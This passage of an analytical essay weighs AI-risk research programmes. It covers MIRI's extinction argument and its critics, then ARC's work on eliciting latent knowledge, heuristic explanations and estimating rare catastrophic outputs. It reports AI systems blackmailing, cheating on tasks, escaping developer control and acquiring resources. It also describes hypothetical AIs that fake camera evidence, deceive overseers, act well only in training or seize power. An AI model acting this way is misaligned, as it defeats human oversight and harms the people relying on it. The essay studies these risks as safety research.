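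The asteroid example shows that people can have past experience and still get only a single chance, but it doesn't show that the experience would be insufficient, which is what near-certainty requires. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had been careless in treating an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle of AI improving itself, as essential to the book, but she still objected to the certainty. In the book's main story, developers leave an AI called Sable to think overnight, and it works out how to escape and eventually take over the world. Defenders replied that earlier versions of Sable had similar thoughts but weren't clever enough to act on them. Collier asked why, in that case, studying those versions would teach people nothing about how to contain Sable.

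She also doubted that intelligence alone is enough to take over the world. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in takeover stories would need many slow experiments. She would agree that superintelligence has an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she does not think the book shows that it certainly would.

The MIRI researcher wrote that one of the most useful things they learned from the book was that its core arguments don't need an intelligence explosion. If someone on MIRI's staff learned this only in 2025, MIRI can hardly have made it clear before. Fast self-improvement had been a prominent part of its case for years. MIRI seems to have moved this idea into the protective belt fairly recently, after years of gradual progress had made it harder to defend. The researcher also said that they and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky, so near-certain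 extinction may not be part of the core that MIRI's staff share.

### Whether any evidence could count against MIRI

Mechanize, a company that sells AI developers simulated work tasks for training their models, made a more sweeping criticism of the book. It wants AI to automate all jobs eventually, and the halt that MIRI proposes would end most of Mechanize's business. The company therefore has a strong interest in MIRI being wrong, which is a reason to check the company's arguments carefully but not to ignore them.

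Mechanize complains that Yudkowsky and Soares support their main claim with parables and an analogy to evolution, and offer almost no experiments. It asks them for predictions about the weaker systems that come first, not for a hostile superintelligence, and says that a theory that makes none is unfalsifiable in practice. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

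MIRI's obvious answer is that an AI with bad goals would behave well until it could take over. This follows from MIRI's theory rather than being an excuse invented afterwards, but it means that good behaviour by weak systems counts for little. Mechanize compares this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison is unfair in one respect. People trust the colleague because they know a lot about human beings, but nobody knows nearly as much about a neural network's goals.

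Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems in an online supplement to the book. They list cases such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, another Claude model cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say their theory that AIs have "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Mechanize answers that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all too human. Critics of Mechanize point to stranger cases, such as a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals and encouraged users to post about them.

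Both sides can explain most of these cases. The theory predicts very little if "alien" covers any behaviour that developers didn't want, and so does the rival theory if "human" covers everything that a person has ever done. The cases show that training often gives developers something they didn't intend, but many people who think extinction is unlikely would agree with that.

Mechanize also disputes the analogy between evolution and AI training. Evolution shaped human desires only through genes, which hold far less information than a brain does, so it had only loose control over what people want. People now enjoy ice cream and use contraception, for example. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly, so Mechanize thinks it is more like a person learning from experience. For example, somebody who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will probably condemn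 it too. One reply is that cultures have also condemned sex outside marriage for centuries, with less success.

This objection is better than the one about cookies because researchers can investigate it. They can train many networks in slightly different ways and measure how closely the results match what they intended.

### Predictions and their dates

Lakatos judges a research programme by whether it is progressive, meaning that it makes new predictions that come true. He does not count it as a fault if the programme's core survives a change of technology, as Newton's laws survived several changes in how astronomers built telescopes. Sabien says that MIRI had been talking for years about deception, hacking and unintended drives, and that current systems now show all of these. The table lists the main candidates for new predictions that came true, with dates.

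| Claim | Date | Made before the evidence? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks have little potential (Yudkowsky) | By 2008 | Yes | False |
| AI will pass almost at once from village idiot to Einstein (Yudkowsky) | By 2008 | Yes | False |
| Engineers might reach superintelligence by methods they poorly understand (Soares and Fallenstein) | 2014 | Yes | Developers poorly understand today's strongest systems |
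| A superintelligent agent will by default seek resources and resist correction (Soares and Fallenstein) | 2014 | Yes | Untested for superintelligence; some weaker agents have sought resources |
| "Alien drives" explain the blackmail, cheating and similar cases (Yudkowsky and Soares) | 2025 | No | Disputed |
| An AI company loses control of its own system (the story of Sable) | 2025 | Yes, but as fiction | Agents escaped OpenAI's control in 2026, without taking over |
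| Superintelligence built with current methods will kill everyone (Yudkowsky and Soares) | 2025 | Yes | Untested |

MIRI's best claim to success is its prediction that AI systems would seek resources and resist correction. In September 2026 Yudkowsky and colleagues reviewed the year since the book came out, beginning with the progress and misbehaviour of AI agents. They described groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, and investigated their own mortality. Few people in 2014 would have expected this from a computer program, but MIRI's researchers had published a reason to expect at least the search for resources.

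But these incidents give little reason to favor MIRI's views over those of other people who worry about AI. Collier writes that many safety researchers expect AIs to seek more power over several years, giving people chances to catch them and respond. Those researchers would also predict that agents would break rules and get caught. So the incidents are good evidence for the belief they share with MIRI, that capable agents may pursue goals nobody intended, but much weaker evidence for the belief that no one can correct this in time.

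MIRI has made few predictions about the steps before superintelligence, though at least some of the technical ones could be predicted. In *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who is also very worried about AI, expected text-predicting programs to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then to act as agents. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up, but most of his political and cultural ones did not.

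Nardo also credits the most successful forecasters with predicting misalignment by "conceptual reasoning", which is how MIRI reached its conclusions. This counts in MIRI's favour, since it suggests that people could learn something true about AI's goals before they had powerful systems to study. By Lakatos's standard, MIRI's programme has made some progress, but mostly on claims its rivals also accept.

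In October 2026 Soares put the odds that humanity doesn't have ten years left at better than even, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. If he is right, there may be nobody left to confirm it. If people are still here in 2036, that will be only weak evidence against his forecast. Somebody who put the chance of extinction in that time at 60% would have given survival a 40% chance, and somebody who put it at 5% would have given survival 95%, so survival would favour the second person by a factor of only about 2.4. The factor would be smaller if governments had stopped AI development in the meantime.

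## ARC and the problem of eliciting what a model knows

In December 2021, a year after MIRI announced that its own research programme had largely failed, ARC published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long account of the problem it wanted to solve. MIRI had spent three years looking for an alternative to gradient descent, whereas ARC took networks trained that way as given and asked how people could get one to report what it knows when they can't check the answer. The paper shortens the name of this problem to ELK. The knowledge is "latent" because it affects the network's predictions without appearing in them.

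### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that contains a diamond, a camera and many locks, traps and other devices. Nobody can operate all the devices well enough to stop a skilled thief, so the owner has an AI do it. The AI includes a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the AI took those actions. People rate such videos by how good the outcome looks. The AI searches many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video should get the highest rating.

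A video of the diamond sitting safely on its stand gets a high rating, but some sequences of actions lead to that video even though the diamond is gone. A thief may have put a picture of the room in front of the camera, or the AI's own actions may have replaced the diamond with a fake. Nothing in the search favors a plan that protects the diamond over one that only appears to.

The owner could install more cameras and point them at one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it. A sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool every camera, and the owner would have to keep improving the cameras to keep up with it.

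ARC's researchers would rather question the predictor. If it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a thief has covered the lens with a picture, then its computation must contain information about the picture. This is roughly what they mean by saying that the predictor knows about the theft. They have no formal definition of knowledge, so they keep to cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the predictor knows. The owner could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked, as long as the predictor honestly answered "no" to the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

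### Two reporters with the same marks

To get such answers, developers would train a reporter, an extra piece of network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. They could train it only on cases where they were sure of the right answer, such as when a weak AI had run the vault and any tampering was obvious. They would have to hope that a reporter trained to answer easy questions correctly would answer hard ones honestly.

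To show how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows that show how each variable's probable value depends on others. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a human is more likely to have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country".

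One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points for the diamond and picks which of the human's options fits. Another, the human simulator, takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe. The table shows how each would answer if asked whether the diamond is still in the room.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
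|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can't recognise the case in the bottom row, so they can't include it in the training data with the right answer. The two reporters give the same answers in every other case, so gradient descent could produce either.

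Mistakes in the human labels would make the problem worse. Suppose humans label 1,000 training cases and get ten wrong. The direct translator gives the true answer every time and scores 990, while the human simulator copies the mistakes and scores 1,000. Christiano and colleagues mostly ignore this difficulty because they think the problem is hard enough with perfect labels.

### The builder and the breaker

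ARC studied the problem by playing a game on paper. A "builder" proposes a way to train an honest reporter. A "breaker" then describes a possible world in which the training would produce a dishonest one. The breaker has to explain how the predictor works in that world and show that the reporter would give a plainly wrong answer even though the predictor had the correct information. The breaker does not have to show that the world is likely. The builder can reply that the world is impossible or inconsistent. If that fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

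The builder might begin by improving the training data. Somebody could operate the vault and try to fool the people watching, then label the results truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator uses number 9. The observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, find nothing and conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulated the observers would give the same wrong answer and be penalized. But the breaker can suggest a reporter that simulates a much more thorough human, who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would get full marks in training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

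AI assistants could teach people some of that physics. The breaker answers that gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow, so the predictor would still have knowledge that people lack. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough, and looked for ways to favour the direct translator even when both reporters gave the same answers.

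Developers could try to favour the direct translator by penalising complexity in the reporter. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, whereas the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, so it might do better under such a penalty.

The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. Suppose the human simulator takes a million numbers to specify, a figure that depends only on how complicated people's thinking is and not on the predictor. The dictionary might take 100,000 numbers if the predictor represents solid objects much as people do. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the dictionary needs rules for finding a person or a diamond among them, and might take ten million. The human simulator would then get the smaller penalty.

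Developers could instead penalise reporters for being slow. The human simulator has to work through a person's whole picture of the world to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But the breaker can again enlarge the predictor. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the translator must look at 1% of them, the translator needs 10¹¹ steps. A human simulator that needed a billion steps would be a hundred times faster.

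The builder can reply that a large predictor has already done much difficult reasoning, which the direct translator can reuse and the human simulator would have to repeat. If the training questions required enough of that reasoning, the direct translator might be faster. But people have to be able to answer those questions, so they may not require enough of it. Adding an impossibly hard question, such as one about the contents of an encrypted message, wouldn't help, since neither reporter could answer it. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the others, and could not rule out that a clever choice of questions would make the speed penalty work.

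ARC also considered penalizing the reporter for both its own computation and the predictor's. The predictor must work out that a thief has taken the diamond before it can predict what the camera will show afterwards, so an honest reporter could often stop the computation early. The breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter trained to limit computation would stop there and say that the diamond is safe.

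### The contest

In early 2022 ARC invited the public to play as builders. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived all the counterexamples published so far, and up to $50,000 for an especially promising one. Entrants could win without solving ELK, as long as ARC needed a new counterexample to break their proposal. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended the contest to newcomers partly because it asked for a single move and counter-move rather than a solution to an overwhelming problem.

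At an early count, the Alignment Research Center had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. Its *ELK prize results* gives the final figures: 197 proposals and awards totalling $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter if its answers helped another AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state, because true answers ought to be useful. But a dishonest reporter could pass information to the other AI in code, through its choice of words. Even if developers fixed the wording, the reporter could still encode information in its answers about things people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

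Another prizewinning idea was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly, as a human simulator's do. Suppose a thief takes one second to put a fake picture in front of the camera, then half a second on the next try, then a quarter. At some point the picture goes up between two frames of the video, and the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe" although almost nothing about the theft has changed. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would change abruptly too.

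Some entrants proposed training a reporter for a very simple predictor, where honesty would be easy, and then updating it in small steps as the predictor grew. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system which learns honesty early will keep it. ARC objected that the predictor might at some point acquire a completely new way of thinking. The honest reporter would then need a completely new way to translate that thinking, and it might be simpler to add a human simulator for that part.

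ARC was surprised by how many entrants had arrived at ideas it had already considered. The entrants had all read the same report and had to answer the same list of counterexamples, which probably steered them toward similar ideas, though the overlap could also mean that there are few good approaches.

### The problem in 2026

Nobody has solved ELK in the form ARC posed it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., June 2026) proves a general version of the argument about the two reporters. If the people or programs marking the answers are always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, a training method that judges a system only by its performance may produce one that predicts the markers' verdicts instead of an honest one. If the markers make mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, a fully capable system is certain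 to copy them.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that dishonest reporters are likely. Gradient descent might happen to find the direct translator nearly every time. The theorem also doesn't exclude methods that look inside the network, which ARC already suspected in 2022 would be necessary. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so they leave out the mismatch of concepts that ARC's own counterexamples depend on. They say their result covers systems without goals, such as LawZero's Scientist AI, though Bengio claims his approach does not need a full solution to ELK.

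Some experimental evidence is hopeful. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's faulty labels and avoided some, but not all, of that model's mistakes. A pure simulator of the weaker model would have copied every mistake it could predict. Harris and colleagues try to use this by telling a model during training how reliable each piece of feedback is. When people use the model, they tell it that its evaluator is perfectly reliable.

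In one of their experiments, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times the reward for correcting it, and a label stated how much the evaluator favored agreement. Models trained without labels accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. Models trained with labels accepted 21.6% when the label said the evaluator did not favor agreement. But in three of the nine training runs, the model did not overcome its habit of agreeing.

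ARC had considered a similar idea during the contest and thought of a counterexample. A model trained on labelled evaluators may learn how each of them behaves, but nothing in its training shows how it should behave for a perfect evaluator that never supplied any data. The improvement in the addition experiment is real, but the researchers knew all the answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about facts that no evaluator knows.

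Other researchers have looked for the knowledge inside the model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A simple statistical test on the models' internal activity could usually still recover the right answer. So a network can contain the right answer in a form that can be read, even while it outputs a wrong one. Here too, people already knew the right answers and could check the test's results against them.

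Asking the model directly may reach only part of what it knows. *AI safety at the frontier*, a 2026 digest of research, describes a paper arguing that a language model can report on a small working memory but not on the automatic processing outside it. If so, an auditor could learn a good deal about a model's deliberate plans by reading this memory, but a fact about the diamond might still lie in the processing that the model can't report. In 2026 Anthropic still cited eliciting latent knowledge as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise.

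ARC has largely given up trying to train reporters of the kind it described in 2021. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes most of the approaches in the original report as alternatives that ARC no longer pursues. By late 2022, ARC was focusing on why a model makes a given prediction about the vault. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish a model that predicts the camera will show the diamond because the diamond is there from one that predicts this because somebody has tampered with the camera. That led ARC to look for explanations of what neural networks compute. ARC changed its method within about a year but kept the vault example and the question, so the particular training strategies were in its protective belt.

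### What ARC took for granted

The work makes little sense unless developers will build powerful AI from ordinary trained networks. ARC's formal statement of ELK starts with whatever network and training method a developer would otherwise have used. A solution must add honest answers without making the system much worse at its job or much more expensive to train or run. Christiano and colleagues considered not building AI whose plans nobody can follow, but they feared that such AI would be so effective that somebody would build it anyway.

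MIRI has the same fear and wants governments to stop everybody, whereas ARC wanted honesty to require so little extra work or loss of performance that nobody would have a reason to do without it. A group counting on a halt of several decades could accept a slow solution that used many more resources, so ARC's insistence on an efficient one is good evidence that it expected competition to continue. ARC kept to this requirement when contest entrants offered ways round it. Some proposed training in realistic simulations, where developers would always know the truth, but ARC objected that the resulting predictors would probably be worse than ones trained on the real world.

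ARC must also have thought that networks may learn important things that people don't know. If people with AI assistants could always learn whatever the predictor knew, they could label the difficult cases themselves and there would be no problem to solve. In one of ARC's examples, AIs are building a complicated factory in Tanzania, and nobody can tell whether it will make tiny drones designed to kill everyone.

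ARC also can't have thought it was safe to train an AI to seek human approval. Christiano and colleagues describe Cakey, an AI trained to bake cakes that people rate from 1 to 10. When Cakey becomes intelligent enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 for the rest of time. MIRI would agree with the moral of this story, as would many researchers who are much less worried.

ARC's researchers could search for a general solution even with a good deal of doubt that they would find one. They needed only a reasonable chance that one exists, which Christiano put at perhaps 50%. He and his colleagues also thought the work would be useful if they failed, because it would show which training methods were likely to break and what to watch for.

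ARC differed more sharply from MIRI in what it left out. Christiano and colleagues listed agency, corrigibility, decision theory and counterfactuals among the topics they were not working on, and these made up much of MIRI's 2014 agenda. ARC expected some of them to come up again, but thought they would be easier to deal with once a specific problem required it. In the vault example, the owner can lose the diamond even if the predictor has no goals of its own, so the example works even for someone who doubts MIRI's claim that a superintelligence would pursue goals. ARC did not deny that claim, and said that every counterexample to ELK could be traced back to an AI that deliberately disempowers humanity.

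### Studying the worst case without expecting it

ARC's papers often feature thieves who deceive every camera and networks that think in ways nobody can follow. ARC chose these cases because of its method, not because it expected them to happen. It wrote in its contest rules that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano and colleagues thought large language models might mostly use the same concepts as people do, and they called optimistic accounts of how AIs think plausible, but they didn't think they knew enough to rely on those accounts.

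They worked this way because a team can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to try one on a real network, and because the networks of 2021 were too weak to show some of the failures that worried them. They compared the breaker's role to that of proof in mathematics or experiment in science. Yudkowsky had recommended a similar approach in 2015, but they noted that, unlike him, they did not claim it was necessary for aligning powerful AI.

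A researcher who gave the worst case a 5% chance might therefore choose this work as readily as one who gave it 90%, so the likelihood ratio between those two beliefs is close to 1. The choice is better evidence of how much time ARC thought it might have to respond to failures. Christiano and colleagues feared that a method that worked on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, before anybody could develop another. If they had expected long warnings and many chances to recover, they could have waited to see which failures occurred.

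## ARC's search for explanations of neural networks

After ARC gave up on training reporters, it wanted to explain why the predictor in its vault example predicts that the camera will show a diamond. A mathematical proof about a large network seems infeasible, so ARC turned to the less rigorous reasoning that mathematicians use when they can't find a proof.

### Estimates that people can revise

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) discusses heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof and may change when somebody notices more structure. They rely mainly on the presumption of independence. Someone who knows the chance of A and the chance of B, but nothing about how they are related, multiplies the two to estimate the chance of both, and revises the estimate if a connection is found.

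ARC's main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is prime, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, or about 5,239 for N = 1,000,000.

But the two are connected. Any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. A prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 is not a multiple of 3 only half the time, instead of two-thirds of the time, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Each larger prime has a similar but smaller effect. Together, the corrections raise the original estimate by about 32%.

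| Structure taken into account so far | Estimated pairs up to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 5,239 |
| x and x + 2 are both odd | 10,478 |
| Effect of dividing by 3 | 7,859 |
| Effect of dividing by every larger prime | 6,917 |
| Primes are commoner among smaller numbers | 8,248 |
| True count | 8,169 |

Christiano and colleagues leave out the last correction because it matters less as N grows, but when N is a million it brings the estimate within 1% of the true count. The table also shows that a valid argument can make an estimate worse, a drawback they point out. The larger primes do affect the count, but including their effect moves the estimate from 7,859 to 6,917, further from the true count.

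A heuristic argument can also be completely wrong. The same reasoning predicts 5,239 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

Still, heuristic arguments are much easier to find than proofs. This one implies that there are infinitely many twin primes, which mathematicians have long tried and failed to prove. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 proved in September 2026 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, still far more than the difference of 2 between twin primes. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for over 75% of the conjectures.

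They wanted to turn this kind of reasoning into a program, called a heuristic estimator, that would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess. Simple designs fail. For example, suppose an estimator always picks the midpoint between the lowest and highest values anyone has proved possible. If A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove or rule out any of the four combinations, the estimator gives each combination a probability of 1/2, and the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

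Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes another property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors easily. If it could predict that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have given a higher one.

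### From prime numbers to the vault

A neural network is also a mathematical object made of many small calculations, so the same reasoning can apply to it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example. A circuit takes three random bits and checks whether the first and second are both 1, and whether the second and third are both 1. It outputs 1 if both conditions hold. Each condition has a probability of 1/4, so presuming independence gives an estimate of 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 whenever all three bits are 1. This is twice the estimate because both conditions depend on the second bit.

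ARC hoped to explain a predictor's behaviour in this way and then detect when the explanation stopped applying. Suppose the vault has two cameras, and in training they nearly always agree about whether the diamond is there because both are pointing at the same spot. Now suppose the predictor evaluates a plan in which both cameras would show the diamond because somebody had fed them old footage. The predicted video looks normal, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for it, so a monitor could flag the plan. ARC calls this method mechanistic anomaly detection and hoped to use it to solve ELK.

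ARC would also use such a monitor in training. In its 2025 plan, a slow, careful checker labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or safe. Developers then penalise the model both for catastrophic outputs and for outputs that the checker labels safe for an unusual reason.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that nobody has managed to turn anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside until it can explain ordinary good performance.

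### Estimating the chance of rare outputs

ARC also had a simpler use for explanations, which was to estimate the chance that a model would do something catastrophic. Developers can test a model a million times and still miss a failure that happens once in a billion uses, and people may use a popular model billions of times. A worse case is a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training. Developers might describe a range of inputs wide enough to include, with some tiny probability, anything the model could meet in use. They could then use an explanation of the model to make the estimate over that range.

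In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate such low probabilities in three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs the token it scores highest as the next one. They used eight kinds of random string, such as Python code and Spanish text. For each kind, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find how often every token came up, then picked 256 tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion runs.

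Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. Random sampling is nearly useless with so few runs, because a one-in-a-billion token would appear only 0.00007 times on average. Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the rare token, then correct for having favored those inputs. Another relies on the presumption of independence. It splits the network's final internal activity into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and pairs each sample's first part with every sample's second part. 65,536 samples can then yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include some very rare events.

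The search methods gave the best estimates. The independence method came next and also beat random sampling.

ARC nevertheless remained more interested in the method that had performed worse. Wu and Hilton explained that searching for bad inputs resembles what developers already do when they try to provoke failures and train them away. The search also fails when bad inputs are too hard to find. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that makes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, output a particular 256-bit string, but we can easily estimate that a random input has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of doing so.

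In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested these methods and found problems with both kinds. The search methods often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had compensated with an adjustment that requires the true probabilities, which developers would not know in practice. The independence method avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Overestimating is safer for somebody worried about a catastrophe, so which method is better depends partly on how much harm false alarms would do.

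Wu and Hilton acknowledged that single tokens are unrealistic examples of dangerous behaviour, since developers could block a dangerous token. The behaviour they feared, such as forming and carrying out a plan, takes many steps.

### Trying to beat random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted the more specific goal of estimating what a network will do at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computing. *Competing with sampling* illustrates what this could achieve. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, but someone who understood the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million runs in total.

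If a network outputs 0 half the time and 1 half the time, averaging its output over 10,000 random inputs gives an estimate that is typically off by about 0.005. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any kind of network there is an estimator that, given an explanation of the network, does at least as well on average in roughly the same time. The explanation can be about as long as the network itself. It must help answer many different questions, because otherwise it could simply contain the answer to one. The estimator must be able to use the explanation, but ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read it.

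The estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this, but roughly it means that the estimator never relies on unexamined cases resembling examined ones. Winer gives an example about the numbers up to 2³⁰, or roughly a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose somebody checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. Random sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. A mechanistic estimator might start by treating the scores as independent coin tosses, so the 100 results give no information about the rest. It would count only the surplus of 20 and estimate the average as 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

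In this case the mechanistic answer is much closer to the truth. Winer wrote that nobody had proved the scores were independent, but that their independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about primes. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

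Avoiding samples matters for safety because a deceptive model's behaviour in tests is not a reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere. But an explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC also conjectures that if training can produce a network, a program running alongside the training can build the explanation with a similar amount of compute. Training would then cost developers about twice as much, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

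### Results on untrained networks

ARC's main result of 2026 is a way to estimate the average output of untrained networks without running any inputs through them. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple layered networks with random connection strengths.

This is possible for a common kind of unit, which passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. If the input follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives the average output as 0.399, while an estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, the method starts with the averages, spreads and correlations of the inputs and calculates the same statistics for each layer in turn. Values in later layers no longer follow an exact bell curve, so the method also tracks statistics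 that measure how far they depart from one.

On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions beat sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the event became rarer, which is what ARC needs for estimating the probability of catastrophes. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for networks of a fixed depth and sufficient width, a version of the method needs far less computing than sampling to reach the same small error.

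The method does worse on deeper networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to improve on it. ARC allowed contestants to use sampling but strongly expected that the best possible methods would not. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an August entry for networks of depth 16, combined a mechanistic estimate, weighted at 75%, with random sampling, weighted at 25%, and did better than either alone. Sampling was still useful in practice, though this doesn't refute ARC's expectation about the best possible method.

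Trained networks are much harder, because training creates structure that an estimator must account for. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, including one with only 432 adjustable numbers, compared with trillions in the largest AI models. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on that network. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of structure in a network. He thinks good toy examples would be a big step forward, but that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

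ARC's results so far therefore support the claim that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling when there is no learned structure, but they provide little evidence that anyone can explain learned structure.

### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he grew very sceptical of its plans. He published his objections in 2025 with ARC's support, and ARC publicised them on its website. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another plans the road in New York. He gave the full plan almost no chance of working, though he said his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%.

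He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data. The reasons they appeared together lie in American history, and nobody expects to find them in the network. ARC must therefore let its estimators accept some facts without explanation. But if they could also accept without explanation that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, they would never reveal a model that behaves well only to gain power later.

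Deciding how much to explain is difficult too. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search for the best explanation might run out of computing power rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, before it reached anything about deception.

Matolcsi also objected to explanations that rely on somebody's goals. He expects to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves, and he doesn't need to know how they do it. A similar explanation of the vault would be that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, but this would be true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture.

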